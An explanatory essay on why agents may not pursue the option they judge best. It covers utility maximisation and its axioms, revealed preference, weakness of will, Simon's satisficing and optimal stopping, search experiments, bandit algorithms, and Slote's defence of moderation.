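# Why agents do not always pursue the option they judge best: satisficing, weakness of will and the limits of utility maximisation

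## Utility maximisation and the steps between options and action

In decision theory, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the standard view, which it calls contested, that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine her choices. This view suggests that an agent will take the option she judges best if she is free to do so. Plato's Socrates held a similar view, and philosophers have argued about it ever since.

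Two ordinary cases are hard for utility maximisation to explain. In the first, a woman who has to move by the end of the month decides that she needs two rooms, a rent she can afford and a commute under forty minutes. The fourth flat she sees meets all three conditions, and she signs the lease that afternoon, though she knows that the city has hundreds of flats she has not seen and that one of them is very probably better. In the second, adapted from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), a teacher is watching television. She thinks that on balance she should be grading a pile of papers, and nothing stops her from getting up, but she goes on watching.

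The renter is satisficing, which means accepting an option because it reaches a set standard. She never forms a view about which flat is best. The teacher has reached an overall verdict on which available option is best. Philosophers call this her better judgement, even if it is mistaken. Acting freely and intentionally against that judgement while still holding it is akrasia, which many writers also call weakness of will.

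The standard model of rational choice, utility maximisation, requires less than its name suggests, so each woman may still fit it even though neither seems to maximise anything.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

To prefer one option to another is to consider it more desirable or more worth choosing. An agent who finds two options equally desirable is indifferent between them. A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do.

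When outcomes depend on chance, maximising utility requires the distances between utilities to be meaningful, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. She most prefers being dry and unencumbered, then being dry with an umbrella, then being wet. If those outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, leaving the umbrella at home averages 4 and taking it guarantees 5, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving it averages 4.4 and taking it guarantees 4, so she should leave it.

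Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used gambles to give numerical utilities a meaning. Someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she finds it exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens when Cardiff has a three-quarters chance, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

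This way of measuring assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility: the average of the utilities of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an option L whose outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Suppose the renter can sign for a decent flat now, which has utility 0.7 to her. If she waits, she has a 60 per cent chance of getting her ideal flat, with utility 1. Otherwise she sleeps on a friend's sofa, with utility 0. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so a maximiser signs now. If the chance of the ideal flat were 80 per cent, she would wait. The break-even point is 70 per cent, because "utility 0.7" here means only that she is indifferent between the decent flat and a 70 per cent chance of the ideal one.

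A renter who signs for a merely decent flat may therefore still be maximising. Someone who sees only the signature cannot tell whether she weighed the risk of waiting or just took the first flat that met her three conditions.

### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves

To justify valuing a gamble at its probability-weighted average, von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences alone and set four conditions, or axioms, on how an agent ranks lotteries.

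- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, then swapping A for B inside a larger lottery, with everything else in it unchanged, never makes that lottery worse in her eyes.

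Their theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ. Multiplying every utility in the renter's problem by 4 and adding 1 gives signing an expected utility of 3.8 and waiting 3.4, so she still signs.

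Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, both formalised the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem so that software could check the proof, so the mathematics is secure. The dispute is about whether a rational agent has to obey the axioms. Completeness requires everyone to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it is not obvious that a rational agent must be able to do this. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people say they would refuse any such gamble, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defends most of the axioms using money pumps, which are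 series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together leave her worse off.

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. In the Encyclopedia's version, one of a hundred tickets is drawn. People first choose between a certain $2,400 and an option that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 tickets and nothing on the last one. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 tickets, where each option pays nothing on the rest. Many now choose the $2,500. No utility function fits this pair of choices, because preferring the certain money requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and choosing the $2,500 on 33 tickets requires it to be smaller.

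Someone with Allais's preferences may still be doing what she judges best both times. She can explain that the chance of getting nothing matters more to her when she could have had $2,400 for sure. Breaking the axioms and acting against one's better judgement can each happen without the other. The teacher's preferences, for example, may satisfy all four axioms. The theorem then guarantees a utility function on which grading scores higher than television, but it doesn't imply that she will grade.

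The representation theorem does not imply that agents have utility functions in their minds. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have argued that an agent can be representable as maximising expected utility without actually doing so. The same agent can also be represented, with different beliefs and a different rule, as failing to maximise it.

### Three uses of the model

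Arguments about whether people "really" maximise utility often go wrong because the two sides use the model for different purposes. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak distinguishes descriptive, normative and interpretive uses.

Used descriptively, utility maximisation is a hypothesis about how people behave. Psychologists and economists have found that people depart from it in predictable ways, and most of those who want to describe choices now use rival models. The most prominent is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people first simplify their options and then weigh gains and losses from a reference point. When utility maximisation is used descriptively, the teacher on her sofa is another observation it has to fit.

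Used normatively, the model is a standard for preferences, and the fact that people fall short of it does not refute it. The standard can be read in two ways. The first is "given your utility function, maximise its expectation". The second is "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise", and the axioms are equivalent only to this one. A teacher who consistently chose television over grading could meet the second standard, since a utility function that puts television on top would fit her choices. To fault her under the first, a critic has to assume that she has utilities which her choices do not track. Buchak thinks this assumption makes sense, but theorists who treat utility as only a convenient summary of preferences cannot make it.

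In the interpretive use, an observer works back from what an agent does to what she believes and wants. Ramsey used this method to measure degrees of belief, and David Lewis later made expected utility maximisation a principle for interpreting people, which he thought was close to true by definition. This creates a difficulty if only maximisers are intelligible, because real people are plainly intelligible but do not maximise perfectly.

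Buchak's solution is to look at an agent's preferences as a whole, find the nearest set that satisfies the axioms, and infer her beliefs and desires from that set. On this method, someone who gets up at seven to run on most days but occasionally sleeps through the alarm prefers to exercise in the morning, and the days she sleeps in count as lapses. This seems right for the runner, but it depends heavily on how often she gets up. If she slept through the alarm on most days, the nearest coherent set might well be one in which she prefers to sleep, and the method would then count a chronic weakness as a preference. Buchak allows that the "nearest" set could be the one that best preserves the values the agent would endorse with a clear head, or the one that best fits other facts about her, including what she says, rather than the one closest to what she actually does. An interpreter who uses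 either of these alternatives is already relying on evidence other than choices.

### Why choices alone cannot show the gap

Revealed preference theory, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, tries to do without that further evidence. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in older models of utility maximisation, preference comes first and choice follows from it. Revealed preference theory instead starts with choice and treats a preference ordering as a formal summary of choices.

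On this view, the teacher who could have graded papers but watched television preferred television. If "what she judges best" just means "what she prefers", and "what she prefers" just means "what she chooses", then the claim that she chose against her judgement contradicts itself. These definitions make such cases impossible to describe, which is not evidence that they never happen. Completeness also becomes true by definition, since an agent who must choose will always choose something.

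Revealed preference theory still has content, because an agent's choices can be inconsistent with one another. If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no consistent ordering fits her choices, and a theorist can establish this without asking her anything. But the theorist cannot tell from choices alone that a person reliably does one thing while reliably judging another to be better.

Economists noticed the threat of circularity early. Sweezy complained that Irving Fisher's maxim "each man acts as he desires" is empty if action is the only sign of desire. Rothbard replied in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that desire is part of the concept of action, so we can legitimately assume that people act on desires and infer the particular desires from their acts. Even if he is right, this shows only what people desire. The teacher no doubt wants to watch television,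 but it does not follow that she thinks it is the best thing to do.

The philosopher R. M. Hare made the stronger claim that to judge sincerely that one ought to do something is to accept a command to oneself to do it, and that accepting the command means obeying it when one can. On Hare's view, the teacher either cannot get up or does not really think that she should. Unlike a bookkeeping convention, this is a theory about what judgements are, so it can be tested against cases like hers, and they seem to count against it.

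Most philosophers and decision theorists now understand a preference as a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them. Revealed preference, which identifies preferences with choices, has recent defenders, chiefly for empirical economics, and it may be enough for predicting how much bread a town will buy. But to find out whether agents do what they judge best, we have to measure the judgement and the action separately, without inferring either from the other. Otherwise a theorist can always pick a utility function after the fact to fit whatever the agent did.

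What the teacher says and does apart from the choice itself is also evidence of her judgement. She may say at eight o'clock that she ought to be grading. She may have set the evening aside for it on Sunday, when no television was on, and she may turn down a dinner invitation because of it. None of this is conclusive. Hare pointed out that people sometimes say "I ought to" and mean only that others would say so, and regret the next morning may reflect a new opinion more than the one she held the night before. Still, when what she says, what she planned and what she gave up all suggest that she judged grading best, anyone who claims that she secretly judged television best has a lot of evidence to explain away.

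### The steps at which an agent can part from the best option

The expected utility model starts with a given set of options and ends with a ranking of them. An actual agent must first find the options, and after ranking them she must still act. She can depart from the best option at any of six steps.

1. Search. She has to discover an option before she can rank it, and looking costs time and money. The renter misses the best flat in the city because she never sees it.
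2. Acceptance. At some point she stops looking and takes something. Her rule may be an aspiration level, the standard that an option must reach for her to accept it. She may also settle for one option with a better one in plain view.
3. Comparison. She may be unable to rank the options she has. If she neither prefers one career to another nor finds them equally good, there may be no best option for her to pursue or to miss.
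4. Motivation. She may reach a verdict and want something else more. The philosopher Donald Davidson split the route from judgement to action into two principles: people want more what they judge better, and they do what they want more if they believe themselves free to do it. In the teacher's case the first of these looks like the weaker link.
5. Delay. Wanting something need not lead to doing it at once. John Locke thought that people can hold back a desire from moving the will while they examine its object. The pause can rescue a good decision, and it can also let the moment for acting go by.
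6. Persistence. Grading a stack of papers takes an evening and writing a book takes years, so a decision has to survive many occasions for dropping it. Richard Holton, in the summary given by *Weakness of Will and Responsibility for Action* (2008), places weakness of will here: it consists in giving up one's resolutions too easily, and acting against one's values is something else.

The same evening of television could result from a failure at more than one of these steps. If the teacher still thinks at nine o'clock that she should be grading, the failure is one of motivation. But temptation may have changed her judgement by then, so that she thinks the papers can wait and she needs the rest. She is then doing what she judges best, but has failed to keep to the plan she made on Sunday. The two cases look identical to an observer. Asking her at nine, and not only the next morning, would help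 to tell them apart.

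## Stopping the search at an option that is good enough

Whether the renter was sensible to stop at the fourth flat depends on how much time, effort and money more searching would have taken, and on what she could have known about the flats she did not see.

### Simon's model

In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that economists had credited people with far too much knowledge and skill at calculation. He found no evidence that people facing a choice of any complexity do, or could, assign a definite payoff to every possible outcome. He wanted an account of rational choice that fitted the information and computing power people have.

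Simon's first simplification of payoffs is to have the agent sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, written as 1 and 0, instead of giving each outcome its own utility. A man selling his house might treat $15,000 as the dividing line. Simon called this line the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

An economist will object that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory and that any rational seller prefers the larger sum. Simon replied that offers often arrive one after another. The seller has to accept or refuse today's $16,000 before he hears tomorrow's offer, so he is not choosing between $16,000 and $25,000. Taking the smaller of two offers he already has would need a different defence. Simon added that if extra money soon stops mattering much to the seller, a payoff with only two values, satisfactory or unsatisfactory, may be a fair approximation to his real one.

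When options come in sequence, a satisficing agent takes the first satisfactory one. A chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. Simon tried this way of searching on two middle-game positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player, but by looking for clearly won positions he needed to examine fewer than 100.

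An agent can also have several aspiration levels. The renter has one each for rooms, rent and commute, and a flat must meet all three. She never has to decide how many minutes on the bus a second room is worth, whereas a utility function over flats would have to specify that trade-off.

The agent's aspiration level can also change. Simon suggested, as a principle he called vague, that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A failing search therefore tends to succeed eventually, because the level drops until some option meets it. The agent can instead widen the search, and Simon thought that more persistent organisms do this more. After a month without success, the renter might settle for one room, or she might start looking in the next town.

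The terms "satisficing" and "bounded rationality", now used for these ideas, do not appear in Simon's 1955 article. He introduced "satisficing" in 1956, and Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, trace "bounded rationality" to his 1957 book.

### Where a maximiser would stop

A maximiser who has to pay for each look will also stop early. Suppose that the values of flats spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the renter knows this, and that each further viewing costs her c on the same scale, in fares and lost evenings. The best flat she has seen so far is worth R. Another viewing helps only if the next flat is worth more than R, which has a probability of 1 − R, and in that case the improvement averages (1 − R)/2. She is indifferent between stopping and looking again when the cost equals the expected gain:

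c = (1 − R)²/2, which gives R = 1 − √(2c).

For any other distribution of values, R is also the level at which c equals the average amount by which one more option would beat R, counting options worth less than R as zero gain.

She only has to consider the next viewing. If it isn't worthwhile given the best flat she has seen so far, no later viewing will be either, because her best flat can only improve. So she should take the first flat worth at least R.

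With c = 0.02, R is 0.8. One flat in five is at least that good, so she makes five viewings on average. The flat she takes is worth 0.9 on average and the viewings cost her 0.1, which leaves 0.8. This equals R because she should accept a flat exactly when it is worth at least as much as she can expect from searching further. In a city of 300 flats, about thirty will on average be better than the one she signs for, but no other search policy would do better for her on average.

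Simon worked out a version of this in an appendix about the house. The seller's best acceptance price on any day equals the price he can expect if he refuses that day's offers and sets his later acceptance prices optimally. If he has a deadline, he can find it by working backwards. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000 with equal likelihood, and he must sell on the third. He can expect $15,000 on the third day, so on the second he should refuse anything less. Half the time he will sell on the second day, at an average of $17,500, and otherwise he will wait for the third day's expected $15,000. His acceptance price on the first day is therefore the average of the two, $16,250.

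Even a searcher who can only rank the options against one another should use a threshold. In the "secretary problem", an employer interviews candidates in random order, cannot return to a rejected candidate, and wants to hire the best one. *Satisficing*, a survey by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, gives the known solution, which is to interview the first 37 per cent without hiring anyone and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of them.

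### Is satisficing only optimising with search costs?

A satisficer whose aspiration level happens to be 0.8 and a maximiser who has calculated R = 0.8 will stop searching at the same flat. Simon's satisficing can therefore look like maximisation that also accounts for the effort of searching.

Simon wrote that if an agent could measure its payoffs and the cost of finding options in the same units, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence, but that agents in general cannot. A seller who has set a lowest price he will accept needs only today's offer to apply it, but to calculate the best such price he needs almost complete information about the probability of every offer on every later day. Simon's ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it in light of the offers he receives until he gets one he accepts, "without ever making probability calculations".

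The two procedures can also lead to different behaviour. After seeing ten poor flats, a maximiser who knows the spread of values still waits for one worth at least 0.8, because the first ten do not change her chances with the eleventh. Simon's satisficer lowers her level. If the maximiser does not know the spread, however, ten poor flats are evidence that the city's flats are worse than she thought, and she should lower her threshold too. A falling level therefore distinguishes the two only when the searcher knows the spread from the start.

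A rough guess at the level does nearly as well as the calculation, as long as it isn't far too high. With c = 0.02, a renter who holds out for 0.7 ends up with 0.783 on average after costs, and one who holds out for 0.9 gets 0.75, compared with the best possible average of 0.8. A renter who insists on 0.99 will view a hundred flats on average and finish with about −1, much worse off than if she had never looked.

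### Deciding how long to deliberate

Working out R takes time as well. The renter could spend an evening with rental statistics to learn how values are spread, but deciding whether the evening would be worth it would also take time, and she could ask whether that time would be well spent. Artinger and colleagues attribute this objection to the economist John Conlisk, who pointed out in 1996 that if computation uses resources, then so does optimising the computation, and so on without end. An agent who had to justify every stop by a calculation would never stop. At some point she has to decide that she has thought enough, by a standard that she has not shown to be optimal. On this argument, satisficing cannot be a special case of optimising, because anyone who optimises has satisficed somewhere along the way.

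The best-known reply comes from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, who set out the idea of bounded optimality in the 1990s. They stopped asking which action is best and asked which program is best for a given machine. If M is the machine and E the range of environments it will face, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = the program l, among those that M can run, with the highest expected utility when M runs it in E.

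The score already accounts for the time spent deliberating, because a program that deliberates for too long acts too late and gets less utility. An agent does not have to calculate how long to deliberate, because l* may contain no such step.

Suppose, for example, that the renter will move many times, half the time to cities where a viewing costs 0.02 and half the time to cities where it costs 0.08. The best thresholds are 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, and she would average 0.7 if she could work out the right one each time at no cost. The best single threshold for both kinds of city is about 0.68, which also gives her an average of about 0.68. Tailoring the threshold to the city gains her only about 0.016 a move, less than the cost of one viewing in the cheaper cities. If working out the right threshold costs more than that, the better program is to hold out for 0.68 everywhere without calculating.

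The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned the idea into a method for studying people, resource-rational analysis. The researcher specifies the problem a person faces, the procedures a mind could use to solve it, and how much time and effort each takes. The researcher then works out which procedure best balances benefit against time and effort, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two differ. Under this analysis, a rule of thumb that looks like a mistake may be the best way for a person to use limited mental resources.

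Bounded optimality answers the charge that optimising under costs is incoherent, because a program can be the best one for a machine even if nobody has proved it. It is much less useful as advice. A renter deciding how long to keep looking would first have to find the best program, which is usually harder than finding a flat. Artinger and colleagues report that few problems of balancing computation against its benefits have an exact solution, and that many are intractable, which means that no efficient method of solving them exists. "Best" also has no meaning until someone specifies the environments and their odds. The example above stipulated both, but Simon said that his seller lacks this information.

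Resource-rational explanations face another difficulty, since nobody can directly observe how heavily the time and effort of thinking weigh against its benefits. A theorist can choose whatever weight makes an observed stopping point optimal, much as one can find a utility function after the fact to fit any consistent set of choices. The explanation has content if the weight is measured independently, or if it predicts how people will search differently when conditions change. Some predictions of this kind have held up. For example, people in experiments switch to simpler strategies under time pressure. But a sensible satisficer would do that too, so a sharper test needs conditions that change the optimal stopping level without changing the level a rule of thumb would set.

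### Experiments on human search

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) reports experiments that come close to such a test. Students chose among amounts of money written out as sums in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". Everyone prefers more dollars to fewer, so the experimenters knew which option was best, but the students had to do the arithmetic to find out. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 sums, and each sum had three or seven additions and subtractions. The students saw a graph of how the values were distributed, so unlike Simon's seller they knew the odds. Most sums were worth a few dollars and none more than $35.

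In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38 per cent of the time, and their choices were worth an average of $3.12 a round less than the best option, a loss of 17 per cent.

To track how students searched, the experimenters gave 76 other students the same kind of lists but changed how they paid them. The computer paid each student the value of the option she had selected at a random moment within two minutes, and she learned which moment only afterwards. She therefore had reason to keep the best option she had found so far selected at all times, so her clicks recorded her search. If she was working through the sums one by one, each click should have taken her to a larger amount. For almost 70 per cent of the students, more than 90 per cent of their switches fitted that pattern. The experimenters focused on the 68 students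 who fitted it clearly better than random clicking would, and found that most of them stopped early if, and only if, they had found an option above a fixed level.

Caplin and colleagues also considered whether students looked at every sum but got some wrong. That model fit the results only if the errors were implausibly large, and even then it predicted better choices from the long, difficult lists than the students made. Errors of that size could not explain why the students nearly always switched to a larger sum.

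Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), list the estimated stopping levels beside the results of the first experiment.

| Sums on the list | Steps in each sum | Missed the best option | Average loss | Estimated stopping level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $0.41 | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $1.69 | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $1.10 | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $4.00 | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $2.30 | $15.54 |
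| 40 | 7 | 65% | $7.12 | $10.84 |

Caplin and colleagues write in their introduction that stopping levels rise with the complexity of the sums, but in Healy's figures they fall as complexity rises, at every list length. The optimal rule predicts a fall, because a longer sum takes more effort to check.

List length is harder for the optimal rule to explain, because the threshold R depends on the cost of a look and the spread of values, not on how many options remain. Healy notes that theory does not predict the rise. For the students' distribution, the stopping formula gives $9.54 as the optimal level if checking a three-step sum costs a student about 36 cents, and $15.54 if it costs about 8 cents. These figures are rough because they ignore the unusual payment rule, but the sums were equally hard on both lists, and it's hard to see why one more should cost about a quarter as much when there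 are forty of them. A student who thinks "with this many, there must be a good one" and sets her level accordingly would produce the same pattern.

The payment rule allowed the sharper test. As the seconds pass, the computer's chosen moment is more likely to have gone by already, so finding a better sum is less likely to increase the searcher's payment. An optimal searcher would therefore lower her level as the round went on. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students did this. They found some evidence that levels were lower overall than under the ordinary rule, as optimal search also predicts. The students apparently responded to the general conditions of the task without fine-tuning their search to it, and the experimenters suggest that the students were satisficing for Simon's reason, using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings. A defender of resource rationality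 can say that recalculating the level every few seconds would have taken more effort than it was worth, and may be right, but nobody measured that effort.

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) found a similarly mixed result when they tracked people's eye movements during choices made under time pressure. People were good at picking the best item they had seen, and their rule for stopping combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

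A student in these experiments who stops at $12 when a $20 sum is further down the list does not prefer $12 to $20. Caplin and Dean (2011) point out in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that a choice made after an incomplete search may show only that the chooser did not know about something better. An observer who applies revealed preference theory to final choices alone cannot distinguish this ignorance from a preference, so the experimenters also recorded provisional choices.

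### Known risks and uncertainty

The students knew the odds, and in that situation a maximiser who can calculate without spending time or effort can't do worse than a satisficer. Artinger and colleagues use "risk" for situations like this, in which the agent knows every option, every possible state of the world, and the consequences and probability of each state. Under "uncertainty", nobody can list all the states and consequences in advance. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of expected utility theory, gave planning a picnic as an example of such a situation and said that the theory should not apply there. Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing is usually inferior under risk but can be highly effective under uncertainty.

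A clear example comes from marketing. Shops want to know which past customers will buy again. Many managers use a single cut-off called the hiatus rule. They treat customers as active if they have bought something within a set number of days, and as lost otherwise. In 2008, Wübben and von Wangenheim set out to show that a sophisticated statistical model of purchasing would beat this rule. On data from three industries, the rule predicted future purchases as well as the model or better. Artinger and colleagues later compared the rule with several competitors on 60 data sets from many fields. It was the best single strategy, ahead of machine-learning methods that used far more of the information.

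A rule that throws away information can win because prediction error has more than one source:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions vary from one sample to another. Noise is the error that remains whatever the method. A model with many quantities to estimate can have low bias, but its estimates also reflect chance features of the customers in the sample, which increases its variance. The hiatus rule has only one number to set. It may be slightly biased, but its predictions hardly vary between samples. An agent who knows the true probabilities has nothing to estimate, so variance doesn't affect her and the simple rule loses its advantage.

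Large amounts of data have a similar effect. The survey cites a comparison on 63 data sets in which simple rules did well when there was little data to learn from but lost their advantage as the samples grew. Whether uncertainty favours a simple threshold therefore also depends on how much the agent has had the chance to learn. The hiatus rule is also only loosely related to satisficing, since it is used to predict what customers will do, not to decide when to stop searching.

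Used-car dealers are closer to Simon's house seller. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that virtually all the dealers they studied start with a high price and cut it by a set amount at regular intervals until the car sells. So two nearly identical cars on the same forecourt can have different prices because one has been there longer. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors cut prices sooner, which makes sense because a car that is priced right should sell faster there. The study shows that the rule describes dealers well and that they adapt it to local conditions, but not that it earns them as much as any other rule would.

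### When the level is out of reach

Everything so far assumes that some option is good enough. If none is, a satisficer will search forever unless her level falls. Computer scientists have studied this problem in a simple setting called a bandit, after the slot machine. An agent faces several levers, or "arms". Each gives a reward of 1 or 0 with its own fixed probability, which the agent doesn't know and can learn about only by pulling. Regret measures how much the agent loses on average, over all its pulls, compared with pulling the best arm every time.

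Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analysed a satisficing rule for this problem. After each pull the agent gives every arm the score

(number of pulls so far) × (average reward so far − aspiration level)

and pulls the arm with the highest score. Suppose it has pulled the first arm seven times for an average of 0.4 and the second arm twice for an average of 0.6. With a level of 0.7 both arms fall short. The scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent tries the second arm, about which it knows less. With a level of 0.3 both arms pass, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, and the agent stays with the first arm, which has the lower average but the longer record. It explores while it is dissatisfied and becomes cautious once it is satisfied.

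If at least one arm exceeds the level, the agent eventually settles on one that does. If the level lies between the best arm and the second best, only the best arm passes, so satisficing and maximising lead to the same choice. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi argue that total regret in that case stays below a fixed limit however long the agent plays, though they acknowledge approximations in the proof. The agent does this well because it was told in advance where to put the level. Without that information, a learner's regret must keep growing, if slowly.

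Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study satisficing as a way of learning, whereas other researchers have proposed it as a safety measure for AI systems. To see what happens when the aspiration level is too high, they set it at 1.0 in 1,000 simulated games with eight arms. An arm could reach that level only by giving a reward every time. The agent never settled on an arm, and its regret grew linearly.

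This happens because, when every arm falls short, each pull lowers that arm's score on average, even for the best arm. Eventually the best arm's score drops below the others' scores, and the agent goes back to an arm it has good reason to think is inferior. Suppose two arms pay out 90 and 50 per cent of the time. They fall short of 1.0 by 0.1 and 0.5, so their scores balance when the agent has pulled the better arm five times as often as the worse. The agent therefore keeps giving one pull in six to the worse arm, however much evidence it gathers.

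Shinriki and colleagues then let the level fall, as Simon had suggested. They kept it somewhat above the best average so far, by a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates against the other arms. If the leading arm has averaged 0.6 and the only other arm 0.4, the level is still 1.0 after the agent has tried the other arm five times, but about 0.65 after twenty. The gradual decrease matters because an agent that lowered its level to the best average at once would give up on an arm after a few unlucky pulls, even if that arm was the best one. The agent's regret was lower with this adjustment than with the level fixed at 1.0 or with another satisficing method. The evidence comes from simulations in which the payout probabilities never change, and there is no proof that the adjustment is optimal.

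## Knowingly taking less than the best option available

Simon's satisficer does not usually know of anything better than the option he accepts. Simon expected a firm that already had several options above its aspiration level to "choose the best of those known to be available". The American philosopher Michael Slote went further, arguing in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985) that a rational person can knowingly turn down a better available option because a lesser one is good enough.

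Slote uses "better" to mean better for the agent, as in more enjoyment, money or well-being. The agent may also consider other things when judging what it is best to do. Much of the dispute about his examples depends on this difference.

### The snack, the wish and the house

Slote thinks that most of us often turn down something we know we would enjoy because we are fine as we are, and that nothing about this is irrational. For example, it is mid-afternoon, and after a good lunch you are neither hungry nor full. A refrigerator beside your desk holds free snacks, and you know you would enjoy one. You are not dieting, saving your appetite or too busy to eat, but you don't take one.

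You may not judge the snack better, though. Perhaps the enjoyment doesn't seem good to you at all just then. Slote admits that this is hard to tell when the pleasure is so small, and he moves to a case with higher stakes. The hero of a fairy tale has one wish, and he asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. When the wish-granter asks whether he would like more, he sticks to his request, even though he knows that more money would make him better off.

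The philosopher Philip Pettit replied that such a hero may be afraid of offending the wish-granter, or of being corrupted or bored by riches. If so, the hero is asking for what he thinks best for himself. Slote agrees that some wishers have such motives but sees no reason to assume that all do. He compares this assumption to psychological egoism, the theory that people only ever seek their own good. Its defenders must find a selfish motive behind every apparent sacrifice. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know in advance that there is a hidden motive, but it does not show how often there is one.

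Slote's third example adapts Simon's house seller. A buyer has made a firm offer and is in no hurry. The seller's agent has told the buyer that the owner is probably out of town and may take three or four days to answer, but the seller hears of the offer the same day. Suppose the offer is $80,000, and there is a one-in-five chance that someone will offer $90,000 in the meantime. Waiting is worth 0.8 × $80,000 + 0.2 × $90,000 = $82,000 on average, and it can't leave him with less than $80,000. He accepts at once anyway, because the price is good enough for him. He isn't anxious, and he doesn't find haggling unpleasant.

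Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, doubts that we should trust our sympathy with this seller. In real housing markets, a seller who puts off a satisfactory buyer in the hope of a better one risks disaster. Slote stipulates that his seller faces no such risk, but our sense of what is reasonable comes from markets where sellers do. This objection seems right about the house but much weaker against the snack example, since people who turn down snacks aren't usually avoiding a risk.

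Slote concedes in a footnote that if a seller has firm offers of both $80,000 and $90,000, moderation is not a reason to refuse the larger one. Holding out for more can seem like "grubbing", he says, but accepting a higher price that someone has already offered does not, and a seller can rarely be sure that he will never need the extra $10,000. So the seller who won't wait for a higher offer may have a reason after all, namely that he dislikes grubbing.

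*We Are Optimizers*, a paper critical of Slote's position, describes a sale without any such reasons. The seller has five firm offers with no delay between them, each 20 per cent above the last, and he cares only about the price. If the lowest offer is $80,000, the highest is about $166,000. It is hard to think of a reason to take the $80,000. But a seller who cares only about the price is not a moderate person in Slote's sense, so the case shows only that an offer's being good enough is not by itself a reason to take less.

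### Pettit's objection

Pettit made that point in general form in 1984. As Slote reports the objection, the moderate person has a reason to choose what he chooses, since it is good enough, but no reason to choose it over what he rejects. The better option is also good enough, so the same reason supports it at least as strongly, and whatever makes it better is a further reason to take it. Schmidtz agrees. A seller who receives simultaneous offers of $200,000 and $210,000 and prefers the larger can't justify taking the smaller by saying it is satisfactory, because both are.

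Slote's first reply is that we do not always need a reason to choose one option over another. He recalls reading that the British statesman Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes looking for a reason to go up the left-hand staircase rather than the right. Balfour should obviously have just picked one. But neither staircase was better, whereas the wisher has a reason to ask for more and, so far, no reason not to.

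Slote's other, more substantial reply is that a moderate person can have a reason of her own for taking less, namely that the better option is far more than she needs. To show that people treat this as a reason, he asks why many of us, offered one or two free copies of the morning paper, would take one. Suppose the second copy would be no trouble to carry and nobody else wants it. We would be equally well off either way, but we don't need two. Another reason he gives is the appeal of staying as we are. If a nervous hotel employee offers to swap your newspaper for an identical copy, you will probably say you are fine with the one you have.

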